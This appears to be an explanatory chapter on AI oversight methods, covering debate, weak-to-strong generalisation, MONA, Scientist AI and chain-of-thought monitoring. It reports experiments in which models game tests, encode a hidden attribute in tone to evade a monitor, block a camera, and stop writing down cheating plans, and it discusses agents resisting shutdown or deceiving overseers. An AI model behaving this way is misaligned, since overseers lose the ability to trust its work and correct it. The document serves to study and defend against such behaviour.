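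If people's judgements are too weak, a designer can try to strengthen them. In *assisted judging*, a model looks for flaws in another model's work, and a person checks the reported flaws. The reader of the dam report then only has to decide whether each reported error is real, instead of searching 200 claims for the five errors herself.

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries, and people who had the critiques found about 50% more. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code. On naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred its critiques to those written by people 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, though less often when it worked with a person. An assistant is least useful when it misses the same mistakes that the model that wrote the answer does,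 because those are the ones the person needs help with.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides which one wins. The winner earns the reward, so each model has an incentive to expose the other's errors.

Irving and colleagues argue that debate could help a weak judge. Suppose an answer depends on 1,024 steps of calculation, far too many for the judge to check. One debater gives the result halfway through. Its opponent must then choose which half contains the mistake, and they divide that half again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle a much larger class of problems than it could by checking a single argument.

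A small test of debate used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only a few pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates about stories that the judges couldn't read. Model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly after a debate and 48% without one, while human judges answered 88% and 60% correctly. Part of this advantage came from the debaters' ability to read and quote the stories. Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared more kinds of task the same year and found that debate helped reliably when the judge lacked information that the debaters had, but results were mixed when the judge already had everything needed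 to answer.

Debate also assumes that an honest opponent can locate the mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how this assumption can fail. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains an error somewhere, without either debater knowing where. The opponent then can't tell which part to attack, so a false conclusion may win even though both debaters know the argument is probably flawed.

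### Learning from a weaker teacher

Another approach accepts that the teacher makes mistakes, and relies on the learner not to copy all of them. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in 2023 as *weak-to-strong generalisation*. People who supervise a superhuman system would be in the position of the weak teacher, so Burns and colleagues put a small model in that position:

1. They trained the small model on correct labels.
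2. The small model labelled new examples, with mistakes.
3. They trained a large model on those labels and tested it against the correct answers.

They measured success as the share of the gap that the large model recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

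When GPT-4 was trained on language tasks with labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap between that teacher's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when an extra loss term favored its confident answers over the teacher's labels. It recovered much less when the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, which is closer to what a developer would need.

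A student can outperform its teacher because pretraining has already given it useful concepts. If the labels for a set of reviews mostly match "positive" and "negative", the student may learn that distinction more easily than it learns the teacher's particular errors. Moses Charikar and colleagues proved a version of this in 2024. When the loss is squared error, and if the set of rules the student can learn contains the true rule and any average of two rules in the set,

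student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher.

If the teacher's average squared error is 10 and the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels is 4, the student's average squared error is at most 6. When the student can reproduce the teacher's labels perfectly, this difference is zero, so the theorem guarantees no improvement.

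A small model is an imperfect stand-in for a human teacher. A large model may have trouble imitating a small model's odd mistakes, but it has been trained on billions of human sentences and can predict human mistakes very well. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their large models' pretraining text included people performing similar tasks, which wouldn't be true of genuinely superhuman tasks. Their results show that a weak teacher can bring out abilities a student already has, but are less reassuring about whether the student will avoid copying mistakes that most people share.

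### Rewarding a step for its foreseen merit

A learner can also exploit a critic through a plan in which no single step looks wrong. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn an undeserved score that none would earn alone. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), removes the learner's incentive to make such plans, even if the critic would never notice them.

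In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts each action to increase

reward now + γ × reward at the next step + γ² × reward at the step after, and so on,

where γ is a number up to 1 that determines how much later rewards count. In MONA, training adjusts the action to increase only

reward now + approval now.

The approval is the critic's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing the results. The learner can therefore still learn to take steps that help much later, provided the critic can see why they would. A value function, by contrast, learns from later rewards, so if a trick earns reward at step 50, the value function will eventually give a high score to the step that sets up the trick.

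Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method on programming. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a requested program and then wrote the program. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the task. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed.

Suppose the task is to write a program that recognises prime numbers. Ten correct tests that mix primes with other numbers earn 1 point, and the program then passes 70% of them, for a total of 1.7. Ten correct tests that use only primes also earn 1 point, but a program that always answers "yes" passes them all, for a total of 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the easy tests because they lead to more points later. With MONA, both sets of tests earn the same, so training doesn't favour the easy ones.

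With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests, so it scored well in training but badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but better on the good tests. The critics' scores were the same in both versions, and both versions tried the cheating strategy during training.

In another test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time, but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time.

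The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to encode nationality in its tone. One application came from a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary presented her finances favourably when she was Welsh, but warned about her small margin when only her nationality was changed to English. With MONA, the model's score was about the highest possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference.

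The last test used a simple grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The learner earned 1 point for each block it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The task was supposed to end when the camera detected a block falling in. A learner that pushes in one block as intended earns 0.9 points if it takes 10 steps. A learner that first obstructs the camera's view can push in both blocks and earn 1.7 points, even if this takes 30 steps. The learner trained with MONA learned to push in a single block, while a learner that optimised over enough future steps learned to obstruct the camera.

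Farquhar and colleagues also used the grid to vary how accurate the critic's foresight was. With a perfect critic, the learner did the task properly when it considered only the current step. With a very noisy critic, it had to consider some later rewards to do the task at all, but when it considered too many, it cheated again. They still found a setting in between where it did the task well without cheating.

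### What MONA gives up

The critic must base its approval on a forecast rather than on what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried a seemingly sensible alternative for the loan task, in which a separate, frozen model made the decision and the result determined the approval. The first model soon learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions.

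The drawback is that the learner can't discover good strategies that the critic doesn't understand. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that experts at first took for a blunder. Move 37, as it is known, turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because no critic would have approved it in advance. They think a MONA system could still outperform people, since a critic can often recognise a good plan without being able to devise it. The method therefore depends on good actions being easier to recognise than to come up with, at least for single steps.

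The experiments provide little evidence of how much performance would be lost by using MONA, because in all three the strategy it gives up is a cheat. A fair measurement would need a task with a legitimate strategy as surprising as Move 37.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming test, the model could write code that looks up the expected answer to each test case, which requires no planning. Flattery also fits in one step, since a single flattering answer can earn a high rating. Smaller steps leave less room for cheating, but each step must still be large enough for the critic to judge. Removing the incentive to plan across steps also doesn't guarantee that a model won't do it. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that a system trained on short-term rewards could still learn to plan, and a model may have other reasons to pursue a goal across many steps.

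Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA for current systems and recommend better monitoring instead. OpenAI used this approach with a model built for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to do unwanted things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures that its existing tests had not caught. The company paused access and, before restoring it to some users, added monitoring that examines a whole sequence of actions. This can catch a plan whose individual steps look harmless, but only if the monitor recognises the plan.

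### Approval before the fact, or rewards from the world

MONA develops an idea from 2014, when Christiano described an *approval-directed agent*, which takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. He contrasted it with an agent that pursues a goal. A capable agent with a wrongly specified goal has reason to resist correction, because correction would stop it from reaching that goal. An approval-directed agent has no such reason, because its overseer would rate resistance poorly.

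The overseer's judgement could limit how good the agent becomes. Christiano's answer was to let the overseer use copies of the agent as assistants, so that the overseer's judgement improves as the agent does. This works only if the assistants help the overseer judge better, and mistakes in one generation of assistants could affect the next.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, the textbook author, took the opposite position in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that a person who rates an action before seeing its results limits what the learner can achieve, because the person can't reward a strategy whose value they don't recognize. For them, a move like Move 37 is a reason for agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on real-world measurements such as exam results, energy use, profits or a person's heart rate.

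Silver and Sutton recognise that no single measurement captures what people want. They suggest that a neural network combine many measurements into a reward to suit each user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the reward, so a small amount of human judgement could guide a large amount of learning.

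Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that such agents could become extremely powerful, and argues that nobody knows how to make them safe. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who works on this type of system. His objection has several parts:

1. An agent can raise almost any measurement in ways nobody wants. It could attach the user's step counter to a machine that shakes paint, or force the user to exercise.
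2. An agent that plans chooses among plans by its learned value function, which may disagree with the reward in unfamiliar situations. People show this when they refuse an addictive drug that their brain would reward.
3. Programmers normally correct such problems by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. A sufficiently capable planner will foresee this and act to prevent it, for example by hiding its intentions.
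4. Nothing in the proposed reward would make the agent care about people for their own sake, so it will cooperate only while that serves its aims.

Silver and Sutton answer the first problem with user feedback. If the step counter shows 40,000 steps on a day the user spent in bed, the user will complain and the reward will change. They add that learning from physical experience takes time, which may slow such agents down and give people a chance to react. These replies are convincing for a fitness assistant that can't stop its user from complaining, but they don't address an agent that can deceive the user, or one that works mostly on computers, where experience accumulates quickly.

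Byrnes doesn't extend the same suspicion to current language models. They get most of their behaviour from human text, so a model that seems kind is probably reproducing human kindness. An agent that learns from rewards alone has no human behaviour to copy. Training a system to copy people first, as is usual, may therefore give it decent habits as well as the ability to succeed, though Byrnes thinks heavier reinforcement learning is already eroding those habits.

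Byrnes's confidence that a friendly agent of this kind would almost certainly be pretending goes beyond the evidence. His argument is about systems that nobody has built, and it assumes that training wouldn't happen to produce a lasting concern for people. But the burden of proof seems to lie with those who propose the reward, and a sketch does not meet it. Byrnes concedes that he has no good plan either. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that using AIs to supervise other AIs is unlikely to help with the systems he expects, so he would not rely on Christiano's remedy.

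### Prediction without rewards for actions

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed training AI without rewarding its actions. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would answer questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to those that fit the data better.

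Such a system could act as a safety check on another AI. Before the other AI acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm as

Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory), summed over all theories.

Suppose one theory has a probability of 90% and predicts a 0.1% chance of harm from some action, while the other has a probability of 10% and predicts a 30% chance. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. If the limit is 1%, the system blocks the action, although the more likely theory predicts a risk below that limit.

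The feedback is instructive, as in other learning by prediction. Bengio and colleagues also want to avoid the faults of a learner that copies human text. An ordinary language model learns to write that a bridge opened in 1932 because people write that. The Scientist AI would observe only that somebody wrote this, and would infer the opening date from all the evidence, including the writer's reliability.

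Silver and Sutton's argument also counts against this proposal, because a system that never acts can't test its ideas. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system could work out which experiment would be most informative and let people run it. That would be slower, and companies that want agents to do work for them may not accept the delay.

It may also be hard to keep the system from becoming an agent. If someone repeatedly asks it which action is most likely to make money, and a simple program carries out each answer, the system and the program together pursue a goal. The proposal would restrict such uses, but the restriction comes from the system's operators rather than from the training signal. Averaging over every possible theory is also impossible in practice, so a neural network would have to approximate it, and the approximation could be worst in the unusual situations where a safety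 check matters most. Still, the proposal removes one source of danger, because a learner that receives no reward for its actions has no reward to gain by manipulating people.

### What the critic is allowed to see

In September 2026 OpenAI recommended that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Seeing the reasoning would seem to make the graders better critics, but hiding it from them is meant to stop models from learning to evade the monitors that read it.

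Suppose a model writes "I'll overwrite the test file" in its reasoning and then does so. A grader reads this and gives the attempt a 0. The model can avoid the penalty equally well by not cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that when they penalised a model heavily for such thoughts, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

If graders see only the result, the model gains nothing directly by keeping its intentions out of its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the reasoning may then reveal things that training rewards the model for leaving out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. A separate monitor can read the reasoning and flag that intention, and the developer can block the response or examine it more closely. The grader can still penalise cheating that shows in the result,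 which OpenAI also recommends.

The result from OpenAI is better evidence for this policy than the loan experiment, in which the model learned to evade a monitor that affected its score. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the sign of the monitor's score by accident, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still left nationality out and encoded it in its tone. They think it already tended not to mention nationality before this training. So the penalty can't have been the main cause of the hiding in that experiment.

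A developer that hides the reasoning from the grader gives up process supervision of that reasoning. Hiding it also doesn't guarantee that it stays informative, since training on the answers changes the reasoning that produces them. OpenAI therefore also tests how well monitors can detect bad behaviour, both during training and before release.

Designers disagree about whether to show the critic an action's consequences. To reduce flattery, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) had people rate advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences. A customer may be pleased when a shop assistant recommends the wrong camera, but not after trying to use it. Farquhar and colleagues object that this method gives the learner a reason to arrange consequences that look good. Which design is better depends on whether the learner can influence how the consequences appear. A shop assistant can't make a bad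 camera take good pictures, but a learner monitored by a camera could block its view.

These proposals start from different resources, so a designer can begin with what is available for the task:

| What is available | Signal to use | Main risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good demonstrations | Correct answers to copy, with corrections on the learner's own attempts if the teacher can give them | The learner copies the teacher's mistakes and stays near the teacher's level | Compare independent teachers, and add scores where somebody can check the results |
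| Reliable checks | Scores for the learner's own attempts, once some of them succeed | The learner finds a flaw in the check, or does harm while exploring | Keep extra tests out of training, inspect high-scoring attempts, and train without access to the outside world |
| Fallible judges | Preferences or approval of single steps, with help from assistants or debate | The work looks better than it is | Have better-informed judges examine a sample, and keep the model's reasoning for a separate monitor |
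| Neither answers nor trustworthy scores | Prediction of events that somebody will later observe | The system gives confident answers that nobody can test | Ask for probabilities, test them on questions that are settled soon, and leave decisions to people |
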